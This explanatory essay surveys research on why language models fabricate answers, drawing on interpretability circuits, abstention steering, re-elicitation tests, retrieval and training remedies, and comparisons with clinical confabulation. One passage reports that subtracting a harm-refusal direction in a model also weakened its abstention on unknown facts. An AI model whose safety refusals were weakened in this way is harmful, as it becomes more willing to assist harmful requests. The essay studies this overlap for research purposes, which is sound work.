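Four sizes of GPT-2, an English base model, also assigned lower probability to invented history than to real history, but did not hedge significantly more on unfamiliar questions. The largest completed "The population of Mars is approximately" with "6.6 billion people". Three Japanese models almost never hedged, though the two smaller ones also did not assign lower probability to invented history.

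Perplexity here measures how unlikely a researcher-written prompt is under the model, not how uncertain the model is about its own answer. Some of the invented prompts were also strange, and a passage about flying might have high perplexity even for a model that had learned little history. For the English and Japanese models, Chen and colleagues measured hedging on a separate set of questions, so they did not show high perplexity and a failure to hedge on the same items. Their conclusion that saying "I don't know" requires explicit training is plausible for models of the size they tested, which had at most 1.6 billion parameters.

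### A circuit that declines by default

Anthropic's researchers found a more detailed mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 chat model, and described it in 2025 in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's online interpretability journal. They used attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly each active feature promotes or suppresses other features and the next token on a particular prompt.

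The model does not recognise the name Michael Batkin. When given the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue, the model added "Pickleball". When asked in the chat format which sport he plays, it apologised and wrote that it could find no record of him.

The attribution graph for the apology showed two competing pathways. Features related to sport promoted naming a sport, while a group of "can't answer" features promoted the apology and had the stronger effect. The chat format activated the "can't answer" features, so the model seems to start every conversation with declining as its default. Features for unfamiliar names also promoted the apology, and they too seemed to be active by default whenever a name appeared.

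In this circuit, the model declines to answer by default. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activated more general "known answer" and "known entity" features. Those suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball".

The researchers tested the explanation by changing the features. Strengthening the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Weakening them in the Jordan prompt sometimes made it output words such as "Hypothetical" instead of an answer.

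Activating the unfamiliar-name features in the Jordan prompt did not make the model refuse, so those features alone are not enough to cause a refusal. In the tests that worked, the changes had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Ferrando and colleagues needed strong interventions too, so other parts of these models probably also contribute to the decision.

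#### The Karpathy error

The circuit suggests one way fabrication can happen. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher at Anthropic, the model replied that it could not confidently name one.

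Batson's name left the "can't answer" features active, much as Batkin's had. Karpathy's name activated several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt, though more weakly, and these prevented a refusal. When the researchers strongly suppressed these features, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined to answer.

The name "known answer" is misleading, because these features were active for Karpathy even though the model did not produce a correct answer. The model recognises both Jordan and Karpathy, which is what the two cases have in common. Once the refusal was suppressed, the model used its general knowledge of Karpathy to make a plausible guess, naming a famous paper in his field.

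The model may still have stored a correct title. Karpathy has written many papers, and the researchers did not test whether a hint or different wording would lead the model to produce one of their titles. The error may combine a retrieval failure with a monitoring failure, as most fabrications could. But suppressing the recognition features was enough to stop this fabrication, so a better monitoring signal would have prevented it whether or not the title was stored.

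Familiarity with Manchester could lead a model to answer the Boardwalk question wrongly in the same way. A gate of this kind could also make a model decline a question it could have answered, for example if it had learned only a single fact about an obscure club.

### The feeling of knowing

The closest human counterpart to this decision is the feeling of knowing, which in Nelson and Narens's account determines whether a person starts searching memory for an answer. Psychologists have long disputed whether this feeling comes from partial access to the answer or just from familiarity with the words of the question.

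Reder and Ritter tested this in 1992 with arithmetic. People had less than a second to decide whether to recall the answer to a problem or work it out. They tended to choose recall when they had practised the same numbers with a different operation, even though they had never seen the answer to the new problem. The practised numbers had much the same effect as Karpathy's name.

Koriat has proposed that the feeling depends instead on how much comes to mind during the search, whether or not it is correct. This also fits the Karpathy error, because a model that recognises his name has plenty of related information available. The two accounts are hard to separate using famous people, because their names are familiar and the model has also learned many facts about them. A better test would use names that appear often in the training text but with almost no information attached, such as names in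 long lists. If the model also answered questions about those people, familiarity alone would be enough to make it answer.

The comparison with people has limits. A strong feeling of knowing only starts the search, and a person can still reject what the search finds. In the Haiku circuit, recognition removes an obstacle to answering, and the researchers did not find a later check on the title. The warning feature in Gemma 2B may be a weak version of such a check. Models that think before answering may also get a second chance to catch the error, but neither study tested this.

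The tendency to decline can also depend on more than knowledge. Another post in the Transformer Circuits Thread reports that asking a Claude model to play a preschool child increased the activity of "I don't know" features, although the model could answer the question outside the role. A person pretending to be a child would also say they didn't know, without any change in their feeling of knowing.

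### Measuring the lean towards an answer

A circuit traced on a few prompts does not show how often the decision goes wrong. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured the decision in ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They identified 17 tokens that usually begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Cannot" and "I", and treated all other tokens as beginning an answer. Their commit-abstain margin is

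Δ = (highest logit among answering tokens) − (highest logit among abstaining tokens)

A model leans towards answering if Δ is zero or more. Suppose, for the Boardwalk question, "The" (for The Stone Roses) has a logit of 5 and "Unfortunately" has a logit of 4. Then Δ is +1, and the model leans towards naming the band. In one of the study's examples, a model had a Δ of +3.25 on an unanswerable question, so the best answering token was about 26 times as likely as the best abstaining one at a temperature of 1.

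The margin describes only the first token, but its sign matched the model's full response 97.6% of the time. It also separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81. But the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

They made the opposite mistake about as often. Averaging the published results over the ten models gives the following rates.

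| Dataset | Why some questions are unanswerable | Leaned towards answering an unanswerable question | Leaned towards abstaining on an answerable question |
|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | Nobody knows the answer, as with unsolved problems and future events | 33% | 24% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | The supplied passage does not contain the answer | 39% | 22% |
| MuSiQue | One of the documents needed for the answer is missing | 10% | 42% |

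The models gave few unsupported answers on MuSiQue partly because they were generally reluctant to answer. They also leaned towards abstaining on 42% of the questions for which they had the necessary documents.

#### Early commitment and late correction

To find the components that influence the margin, Nguyen and colleagues gave each candidate attention head and feed-forward sublayer an adjustable gate. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, once with added pressure to open every gate and once with added pressure to close every gate. The circuit consists of commitment-promoting components, whose gates stayed open under pressure to close, and abstention-promoting components, whose gates stayed closed under pressure to open.

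The circuit contained 2.0% to 11.8% of each model's components, with a median of 5.2%. Those components' contributions alone gave the same sign as the full margin 88% of the time.

On unanswerable questions, the running total of contributions rose towards an answer through about the first 80% of the layers, whether or not the model eventually answered. It then dropped sharply if the model abstained, but if the model answered, it kept rising until about 90% of the way through and fell too late. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models commit early and that the later correction is often too weak. The late layers also largely determine the next token, so part of this pattern may just be the model turning its decision into a word such as "Unfortunately".

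The names of the two groups can be misleading. The gates respond to the difference between a component's effects on answerable and unanswerable questions, so the labels do not depend on which way it pushes. In the paper's example, an "abstention-promoting" component pushes towards an answer on both, adding 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. By the same rule, a component that pushed strongly towards abstention on unanswerable questions and had no effect on answerable ones would count as commitment-promoting.

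This may explain why removing the commitment-promoting components mostly made the models switch from abstaining to answering, a result that Nguyen and colleagues found counterintuitive. The switch would make sense if some of those components had been detecting unanswerable questions. When the researchers amplified the two groups instead, each seemed on average to push in the direction its name suggests. Making the abstention-promoting components up to three times as strong mostly exchanged one kind of error for the other. Unsupported answers fell from 29.6% to 19.7% of unanswerable test questions, but wrongful abstentions rose from 32.0% to 41.5% of answerable ones. Amplifying the commitment-promoting group had the opposite effects.

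#### A policy that reads the circuit

Nguyen and colleagues next trained a small neural network to decide whether the model should answer, using the separate contributions of 16 to 64 circuit components. It was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. A similar network given randomly chosen components from outside the circuit did no better than the margin, so the choice of components matters. The original network also beat the margin on two datasets it had not been trained on, by an average of 6.9 percentage points.

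Most of the gain came from answering more of the answerable questions, with wrongful abstentions falling from 32.0% to 12.7%. The reduction in fabrication seems more modest. If the test questions are split evenly between answerable and unanswerable, as they appear to be, the overall accuracy implies that unsupported answers fell only from 29.6% to about 24.5%.

The paper describes unsupported answers as "a failure of control rather than of knowledge", but its results suggest that the problem is partly one of monitoring. The policy raised the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.86, which would have been impossible if the margin already carried all the available information and the models only needed a different threshold. The separate components therefore hold information that is lost when the model adds them together. HaMI, an existing detector that reads full hidden states, scored 0.84, so much of this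 information is available without finding the circuit first.

### Unanswerable questions and missing knowledge

The three datasets test whether a model recognises questions with no known answer, such as those about unsolved problems or next century's politics. A model can learn to recognise such questions as a type, just as a person can decline to predict the weather on a date in 2090 without searching their memory. Recognising a gap in its own knowledge is a different task. The Boardwalk question, for example, has an answer, but nothing in its wording indicates whether a particular model has learned it.

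In SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, the model can compare the question with a supplied passage. To decline, it must notice that the passage lacks information needed to answer, but it doesn't need any record of what it learned in training.

A model could therefore do well on all three datasets and still credit Karpathy with the wrong paper. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study wrong answers to answerable questions. Their 27% is the rate of leaning towards unsupported answers on these tests, and the rate for missing facts could be higher or lower. To measure it, an experimenter could take ordinary factual questions with the same wording, sort them by whether the model can recall the answer under any prompt, and calculate the margin for each group. The questions would need to include some about familiar people for whom the model lacks the requested fact, since these separate recognizing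 a person from knowing the answer.

### Directions for different kinds of abstention

Models decline to answer for reasons other than ignorance, and different kinds of abstention may share part of a mechanism. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared ambiguous questions, questions beyond the model's knowledge and harmful requests. For each kind, they wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in the part that should cause the model to abstain. One pair asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, an invented novel. They calculated an abstention direction for each kind from 64 pairs, using the same difference of averages as Armstrong and colleagues' correctness direction, and scaled it to length 1. They tested each direction on 128 new pairs, mainly in Qwen3-4B, a small model that generates reasoning before its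 answer.

Adding a direction in the middle layers could make the model abstain more often, and subtracting it could make the model abstain less. Asked when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance, the model first replied that Senator Robert Dole had introduced one in 1940, which is false because Dole was a teenager then. With the ambiguity direction added, it asked which bill the user meant. But adding the directions also made the model decline more of the answerable questions, so the experiment shows that they control how often the model abstains more than that they improve its judgement of when to abstain.

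The directions for the three kinds of abstention overlapped a little. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.19 between missing knowledge and harm, 0.16 between missing knowledge and ambiguity, and 0.09 between ambiguity and harm. All three values are larger than those for random directions, which stayed within about 0.02 of zero.

Even a small overlap can have consequences. The model was asked who plays Susie Trenton, an invented character, in the film *When We First Met*. It originally wrote in its thinking that it did not recall anyone of that name, and it did not commit to an answer. When the researchers subtracted the direction for refusing harmful requests, it named Emily Lacey, an actress who does not exist either. Weakening one kind of refusal had also weakened the other, even though the question had nothing to do with harm.

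Itai and colleagues tested only two small models, and all their questions about missing knowledge used invented names. Like the Batkin prompt, these questions test how a model handles unfamiliar names, so they don't show whether the same direction responds when a model recognises a name but lacks the fact.

Researchers disagree about how much the mechanisms behind knowledge-based and safety-based refusals overlap. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that the two kinds of refusal share a dominant direction and diverge sharply only in the final layers. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Aaliyan that found different dominant directions for the two. Differences in prompts may explain some of the disagreement, since Itai and colleagues got consistently weaker steering effects from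 directions based on unmatched prompts than from those based on their matched pairs. If the mechanisms overlap, developers who try to stop a model from saying "I don't know" too often could also make it more willing to help with harmful requests.

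## Remedies for a retrieval failure

If a model has stored the answer to the Boardwalk question but the question does not bring it out, developers can reword the question, which may give the model a better cue. They can also let the model search for longer, by sampling more answers or allowing more reasoning. Or they can attach a document that contains the answer, so that the model has little left to recall. Clinicians have tried similar remedies with confabulating patients, using prompts, diaries and memory books. Rewording and longer search can only work if the model has stored the fact, so it makes sense to check that first.

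### The re-elicitation test

Kim and colleagues' re-elicitation test repeats a failed question in many wordings and settings. The replies determine which of three labels the question gets.

- Semantic illusion: at least one version of the question produced the right answer.
- Expressed uncertainty: no version produced the right answer, but at least one reply admitted doubt.
- Confabulation: every reply was wrong and none admitted doubt.

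Their "confabulation" is much narrower than the clinical term. Clinicians count a false memory as a confabulation whether or not a different question would have elicited the true one. A semantic illusion shows that the fact was available to the model, which might still have missed it through poor retrieval or poor checking. Plainer names for the two kinds of confident mistake are recoverable errors and persistent errors.

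Kim and colleagues recommend about ten paraphrases, because labels based on ten agreed well with labels based on all 30 (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Ten paraphrases will still miss some facts that are hard to retrieve. If a model has a 5% chance of answering correctly on each paraphrase, and the attempts are independent, it has a 40% chance of answering correctly at least once in ten attempts and a 79% chance in 30.

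### Offering "I don't know"

The researchers labelled the errors of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on trivia and other factual questions. They then repeated this with an extra instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain.

| Instructions | Recoverable | Persistent | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three that ask only for an answer | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| The same three, plus one that offers "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |

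The models replaced most of the persistent errors with expressions of uncertainty. They may already have had a good warning signal that their instructions partly kept out of the answer, since a model that follows an instruction to output only the answer will rarely voice doubt, however good its monitoring.

But the labels can't show how good the monitoring is, because a single uncertain reply moves a question out of the persistent group. With ten paraphrases and five randomness settings, the new instruction adds about 50 replies per question. If a model said "I don't know" at random in 5% of them, 92% of questions would have at least one such reply. The real figure would be lower because replies to the same question tend to resemble each other, but fairly uninformative hedging could still produce much of the shift. The table also leaves out the questions that the models answered correctly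 the first time, and a useful warning has to appear less often on those.

*Not One Belief* (2026) made that comparison with another small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers took 81 trivia questions that the model had answered wrongly twice in a row and told it that it could abstain. It abstained on 94% of them, but also on 62% of the questions it had answered correctly both times. These rates give a d′ of about 1.2, so the model has some ability to tell its wrong answers from its right ones, but a developer who relied on this instruction would lose most of the right answers.

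### Which errors the remedies corrected

Kim and colleagues re-evaluated published methods, including seven that estimate a model's uncertainty. When "I don't know" was not offered as an option, these seven corrected about 30% of the recoverable errors they flagged and 4% of the persistent ones. They also failed to flag about a third of each kind, so they corrected roughly 19% of all recoverable errors and 3% of all persistent errors.

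Only methods that supply outside knowledge corrected a meaningful share of persistent errors, about 20% of those they flagged. That share is surprisingly low, since these methods should work even when the model lacks a fact. Kim and colleagues suggest that the added material often did not contain the missing fact. These methods also flagged all three kinds of response at similar rates, so they were applied to errors that a method needing less computation might have fixed.

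One might object that persistent errors resist correction by definition. Kim and colleagues reply that they used the paraphrases only to assign labels and gave the correction methods only the original question. This fairly answers the charge of outright circularity, but a question that a model has answered correctly at least once is more likely to be answered correctly after almost any change. The gap is therefore stronger evidence that the labels predict which errors can be fixed than that the errors have two separate causes.

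The best way to detect an error also depended on its type. Methods that estimate uncertainty from the wording of the answer were best at finding expressed uncertainty and worst at finding persistent errors, while methods that use hidden states found persistent errors more often than recoverable ones. The seven uncertainty-based methods gave their highest average score to responses labelled as expressed uncertainty (0.61, against 0.54 for persistent errors and 0.43 for recoverable ones). A detector can therefore appear effective by flagging doubts the model already expresses. When the model was offered "I don't know" as an answer, few persistent errors remained, and the detectors missed half of them.

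Repeating a question does not give the model a better cue. When *Not One Belief* re-asked the 81 questions in the same conversation, the model had corrected one answer by the third turn and only three by the tenth. Asking the original question in a fresh conversation corrected none.

### Cues and diaries for patients

*Exploring the clinical management of confabulation within neuropsychology services* (Brooks, 2022) reviewed 13 studies of psychological and practical treatments for confabulation after brain injury. Ten were case studies, and the 13 studies covered 132 people in total.

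Several of these patients improved. A 51-year-old man with a treated aneurysm learned to check his beliefs against a diary, with prompts from his family. After five weeks he no longer acted on his confabulations, and they no longer caused conflict with his wife. Another man used a memory book containing the day's events, maps, and the names and photographs of his therapists. His confabulations had stopped after six months, and he returned to work.

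But these recoveries are weak evidence that diaries help. Treatment began seven weeks after the first man's injury and three months after the second's, and most of the spontaneous confabulators whom Schnider's group followed stopped confabulating within a year anyway. The two men also received several treatments at once. A diary can supply a forgotten fact or let the patient catch a false memory, so even a clear success would not show that retrieval had been the problem.

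A less encouraging study in the review followed 15 people with ruptured aneurysms, who practised everyday tasks with cues and a time planner. They became more independent, but confabulation continued in eight of the 13 for whom the study reports this outcome.

The best evidence comes from a study of people with Korsakoff's syndrome, 52 of whom received errorless learning and 31 of whom did not. In errorless learning, carers give the right information at each step so that the patient does not have to guess. Provoked confabulation fell only in the treated group, and spontaneous confabulation did not change in either group. That is the expected result if provoked confabulation comes from struggling to retrieve something and spontaneous confabulation has another cause. However, patients were not assigned at random, and carers were also trained to avoid asking questions, which gives patients fewer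 occasions for provoked confabulation whether or not their memory improves.

Francis, MacCallum and Pierce (2022), in *Interventions for confabulation*, reached a similar conclusion from 11 studies. Most of the treatments reduced or eliminated confabulation, but most of the studies were of poor quality.

*Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* (Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues, 2017) gives reasons why diaries often fail these patients. Some cannot write or see well enough to keep one, and some have memories too poor to use one. Others don't know that anything is wrong with their memory, so they consider a diary useless. An outside record only helps people who consult it, and those who feel certain have little reason to do so.

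One way around this is to make consulting the record a habit. According to *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome*, people with this syndrome can still learn new procedures, and memory aids use this ability. A patient might learn to open the diary every morning without feeling a need for it. The evidence is still limited. *Memory rehabilitation* reports that reviews recommend combining external aids with mental strategies, such as imagery, mainly for people with mild to moderate impairments.

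### Documents and web search

For a model, the outside record is usually a document or the results of a web search, and it can work very well when it contains the answer. In *Not One Belief*, putting the right answer into the conversation corrected 75–95% of the 81 stubborn errors, depending on the wording, and a hedged version still corrected 79%. Copying doesn't fully explain this, because when the message used an alternative name for the answer, the model got 77% of the questions right but used that name only 49% of the time. When the answer was given as a retrieved note, the model switched to a wrong answer on only four of the 114 questions it already got right.

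In that experiment the researchers already knew the answer, but a real system has to find it, and the model then has to use it. In *RAG-Stress* (2026), two models trained to work with search results answered only 78–85% of questions correctly, even with the evidence in the prompt. *SoK* (2026), a survey of retrieval systems, cites a study in which legal research tools fabricated up to 33% of the time. It lists several causes: the documents may be on the right topic but lack the needed fact, they may contradict each other, or the model may overlook something in the middle of a long text. A system that searches repeatedly can also build on its own mistake. For example, a model that has wrongly settled on The Stone Roses might search for that band's early gigs and find plenty of material about them.

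Some of these errors are additions to an otherwise faithful answer. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes dates, figures and causal links that appear in an answer but not in the document, and that read just like the supported statements. Deleting such a statement is safe but loses information, while the model may make another error if asked to rewrite it.

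How much search helps depends on what the model already knows. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), web search helped five Qwen3 models find and correct fabrications in text, but the stronger models gained little. Search can also make estimates less accurate. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked four models to estimate quantities from sources such as salary and health data. With search, the median error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet and 77% for Gemini Pro. Only GPT-5.2, the weakest of the four in this test, seemed to benefit, and that gain could have been due to chance. The test used only 25 questions per dataset, and estimating a quantity is different from recalling a name, so these results support caution more than a general conclusion about search.

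Models often decide for themselves when to search, so they may not search when they need to. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) instructed five commercial models to search only for current information or for "obscure facts you do not know". A model can follow that instruction only if it can tell which facts it does not know. If its familiarity with Manchester makes The Stone Roses seem like a safe answer, it will not search.

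*Search, Do not Guess* (2026) trained small models to search every time. The number of searches per question rose from 1.7 to between 2.5 and 2.8, and a model with 1.7 billion parameters matched one with 8 billion on a set of questions that each require several facts. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the search results with failed ones, the trained models lost about 2 points, while the untrained ones lost about 12. A model that always searches doesn't have to recognize when it doesn't know something, but it also runs many unnecessary searches.

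### Training a model to recall

Developers can also try to make stored facts easier to reach. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers to each question and training makes the better ones more likely. The model had to answer without reasoning first, and scored 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. In a typical version of the method, each answer's effect on training depends on how far its score r is above the average for its group of K answers:

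A_k = r_k − (1/K) Σ_j r_j

Suppose a model gives eight answers to the Boardwalk question and only one is Oasis. The average score is 0.125, so Oasis gets +0.875 and each wrong answer gets −0.125. If all eight are wrong, each gets zero and the model learns nothing from that group. The method therefore works only if the model sometimes gives the right answer.

Yang and colleagues removed test questions that asked about the same facts as the training questions. The table shows percent accuracy before and after training.

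| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 30.2 → 46.4 | 22.8 → 36.9 | 21.4 → 34.1 |
| TriviaQA | 63.5 → 69.9 | 54.9 → 65.9 | 49.4 → 59.9 |
| PopQA | 23.5 → 31.4 | 21.1 → 27.5 | 17.0 → 22.3 |
| SimpleQA | 5.4 → 4.7 | 3.6 → 4.3 | 4.2 → 3.9 |

The gains on the first three benchmarks are large, given that the training taught the models none of the tested facts. A simpler form of extra search, taking the most common of 32 answers, helped only slightly, because voting fails whenever the most common answer is wrong. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) calls such recurring errors "stubborn hallucinations".

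To see where the gains came from, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each Natural Questions item before training. When 9 to 16 of the 128 were right, training corrected about 52% of the model's errors. When none were right, it still corrected 6–13%. With one or two attempts, the trained models did about as well as the original models did with 16 to 32, but the difference nearly disappeared when both had 256 attempts. So training mostly made the models more likely to give correct answers that they could already produce, but rarely did.

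If a model can fail 128 times and still recover the answer after training on other facts, a persistent error in the re-elicitation test doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact either. But some of those recoveries may be better guesses. A model that has learned what kind of answer fits a question will be right more often even when it hasn't stored the specific fact. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, noticed that their trained model sometimes seemed just to guess more accurately after brief reasoning.

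Ma and Hewitt trained GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons before it answers, on TriviaQA. Its accuracy rose by 27 points when they required an exact match, but by only 10 when they accepted any answer that contained the right name, so much of the apparent gain came from how the model worded its answers. On other benchmarks, accuracy under the more lenient measure rose by at most 4 points, and on SimpleQA by only 0.6. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) objects that Ma and Hewitt did not separate better access from exposure to new data. It reports that after training on rare facts, a model could produce common facts that it could not produce before. This is better evidence of improved access, and it agrees with the results of Yang and colleagues.

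Training of this kind could make fabrication worse by encouraging guesses. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong name, while a guess might be right. Yang and colleagues reported accuracy but not abstention, so it is unclear whether their models became more willing to guess. Even after training, Llama answered fewer than half of the Natural Questions items correctly.

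### When longer reasoning backfires

Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning can help a model recall a stored fact that it misses when asked directly. More reasoning is not always better, however. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, varied how long 14 models reasoned before answering factual questions without search. They told all but two of the models to answer only when sure.

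Accuracy mostly changed little, even for o4-mini, which wrote more than eight times as much. Wrong answers often increased. On SimpleQA, the share of questions answered wrongly rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. Two models improved, Grok-3 mini by 4 points and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 by 12.

Most of these changes occurred because longer reasoning made some models more willing to answer and others less willing. Of gpt-oss-20b's new errors on SimpleQA, 95% were on questions it had declined when it reasoned less. When longer reasoning helped Grok-3 mini avoid an error, the model abstained in 93% of cases and found the right answer in only 7%. Longer reasoning therefore did little to improve recall.

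Reasoning for longer can lead a model to fabricate an answer, as a reasoning trace from gpt-oss-20b shows. The model was asked when a researcher had received an honour. At low effort, it considered a few possibilities and declined to answer. At high effort, it wrote "maybe in 2005", invented supporting details, and ended up "fairly sure" of the wrong year. Koriat's account of the feeling of knowing would predict something like this, because a longer search brings more to mind, which raises confidence even when none of it is true.

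Zhao and colleagues also report that, on SimpleQA, wrong answers first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort but 17% of the way through at high effort. They take this as a sign of confirmation bias. But the reasoning was more than eight times as long at high effort, so the wrong answers probably appeared after more words. Better evidence of confirmation bias is that wrong answers recurred more often in the longer traces, frequently with invented details.

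Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why longer reasoning has limits. Some facts, such as a person's birthday, can't be worked out from anything else. A model that reasons without search has only the question and its own parameters to work from, so it can't learn a birthday that neither contains. This is right, but it limits only what the model can know. Reasoning could still bring out a fact that the parameters do contain, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some thinking can be better than none.

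The study did not separate missing facts from stored ones, so it does not directly show that longer reasoning is more dangerous when the fact is absent. An experimenter could test this by using the re-elicitation test to sort questions into those two groups, then varying reasoning length within each.

### The Boardwalk question from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to know why a small model answers the Boardwalk question with The Stone Roses. The results in this example are invented.

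1. The developer writes ten paraphrases, such as "Which well-known group made its live debut at the Boardwalk?" None of them mentions Manchester or a date, because either would be a hint.
2. The model answers each paraphrase twice, once under an instruction to give only the answer and once under an instruction that offers "I don't know". Of the 20 replies, 13 are The Stone Roses, four are "I don't know" and three are Oasis.
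3. The developer labels the error recoverable, since a right answer takes precedence over an expression of doubt.
4. The three right answers might be luck. A model that guessed Oasis 10% of the time for any question about a famous band would produce it about twice in 20 replies. So the developer puts the same paraphrases to the model about a different club, where another band made its debut. Oasis never comes up, which makes a stored link with the Boardwalk more likely.
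5. Taking the most common answer would return The Stone Roses by 13 to three, so the developer lets the model reason briefly instead. It lists some Manchester bands and names Oasis in eight of ten attempts. The developer also tries the same setting on questions about invented clubs, to check that reasoning has not made the model readier to guess.

If Oasis had never come up, the next step would have been to give the model a history of the club. Replacing Oasis in that text with another band would then show whether the model was using the document. It would also be worth trying a version that omits the band's name. If the model still names The Stone Roses after reading it, the model has a monitoring or answer-control failure that a better document search would not fix.

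## Remedies for a monitoring failure

A model that can't retrieve "Oasis" can still avoid a fabrication if "The Stone Roses" is flagged as doubtful and the model withholds it. Developers can create or improve that warning, or they can make the model act on it. A model that declines more questions will make fewer errors even if the warning is no better, so a warning is useful only if it removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones.

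### Training patients to check

Triviño and colleagues tested a treatment on 20 patients with brain injuries, half of them caused by strokes. Relatives or doctors had reported the patients' confabulations for at least three months without improvement, and all the patients acted on their false memories, for instance by trying to leave for work. Ten patients had nine sessions over three weeks, while the other ten waited.

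In each session, the patient studied 12 items, such as words, news stories, or photographs from their own life. The patient recalled them immediately and again ten minutes later, and said where each one had come from. The therapist then showed the original item again for every error, so the patient could not dispute it. The therapist also told the patient to pay closer attention and think before answering, and said that "not answering is better than guessing". The treatment therefore addressed both the warning and control.

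Before and after the three weeks, both groups did similar tests with new material and no feedback. The table gives the average number of responses per patient.

| | Treated, before | Treated, after | Waiting, before | Waiting, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulations | 30.0 | 8.1 | 29.9 | 35.5 |
| Correct answers | 22.0 | 42.6 | 20.9 | 22.0 |
| No answer | 26.3 | 22.3 | 29.5 | 19.2 |
| Errors about the source | 25.1 | 12.2 | 25.7 | 30.2 |

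The share of treated patients' answers that were correct rose from 42% to 84%. This improvement did not come from staying silent more often, and a stricter threshold for answering could not have doubled their correct answers. Corrective feedback helped much less for most of the language models that Ranjan and colleagues tested on source judgements, where it mainly shifted errors from one label to the other.

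Five of the waiting patients later had the treatment, and their confabulations fell to an average of 11.0. Only two of the 15 treated patients still acted on confabulations afterwards, and they did so occasionally.

The follow-up data are limited. Three patients averaged 14.7 confabulations after three months, one had none after nine months, and one had six after 18 months. Triviño and colleagues' claim that the effect persisted beyond 18 months therefore rests on one patient. They also assigned patients to groups in turn at first and later by where they lived, rather than at random, and the waiting group received no comparable attention from a therapist. Still, the waiting group got worse, so spontaneous recovery is a poor explanation for such a large difference.

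Triviño and colleagues think the results point to a fault early in retrieval. In their account, several memories normally compete, and the conflict between them triggers a slower check. In confabulating patients, one memory comes up without competition, so the check never starts. The researchers infer that the patients could still check their memories once something warned them to, since nine sessions could hardly have rebuilt a lost ability.

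This is a reasonable inference, but the sessions trained attention, retrieval and checking all at once, so the trial cannot show which of them mattered. Closer attention during study would also produce more correct answers, by improving encoding. A standard word-recognition test provides better evidence for a sharper warning. Treated patients recognised about as many of the 16 studied words as before (12.6, then 13.2), but wrongly accepted fewer new ones (12.5, then 7.4).

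Earlier self-monitoring training took much longer. Triviño and colleagues describe a patient whom Dayus and Van den Broek treated in 2000 for both swearing and confabulating. He pressed a hand-held clicker whenever he noticed himself swear, and the therapists rewarded him for noticing. After 51 sessions over three months, his confabulations had fallen too, as they had predicted. In another case, therapists compared the confabulations in a patient's diary with reality, and the patient improved after 76 sessions alongside ordinary rehabilitation. The clicker case tests monitoring more directly, because practice at noticing swear words doesn't supply missing memories. But with one patient and no comparison group, it does little more than justify a trial of the approach.

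### Why guessing pays

Developers have a version of the same problem if their tests teach models to ignore doubt. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most of them do. Let q be the probability that a model's best answer is right. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, the expected score is

answering: q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q

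declining: 0

Since q is never below zero, guessing never loses, and it gains whenever the guess has any chance at all. Now suppose that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering becomes

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only when q is greater than t. With t = 0.75, an error costs 3 points. A model that is 80% sure of Oasis expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. A model that is 60% sure of The Stone Roses expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should decline. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which is a slip. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two thirds.)

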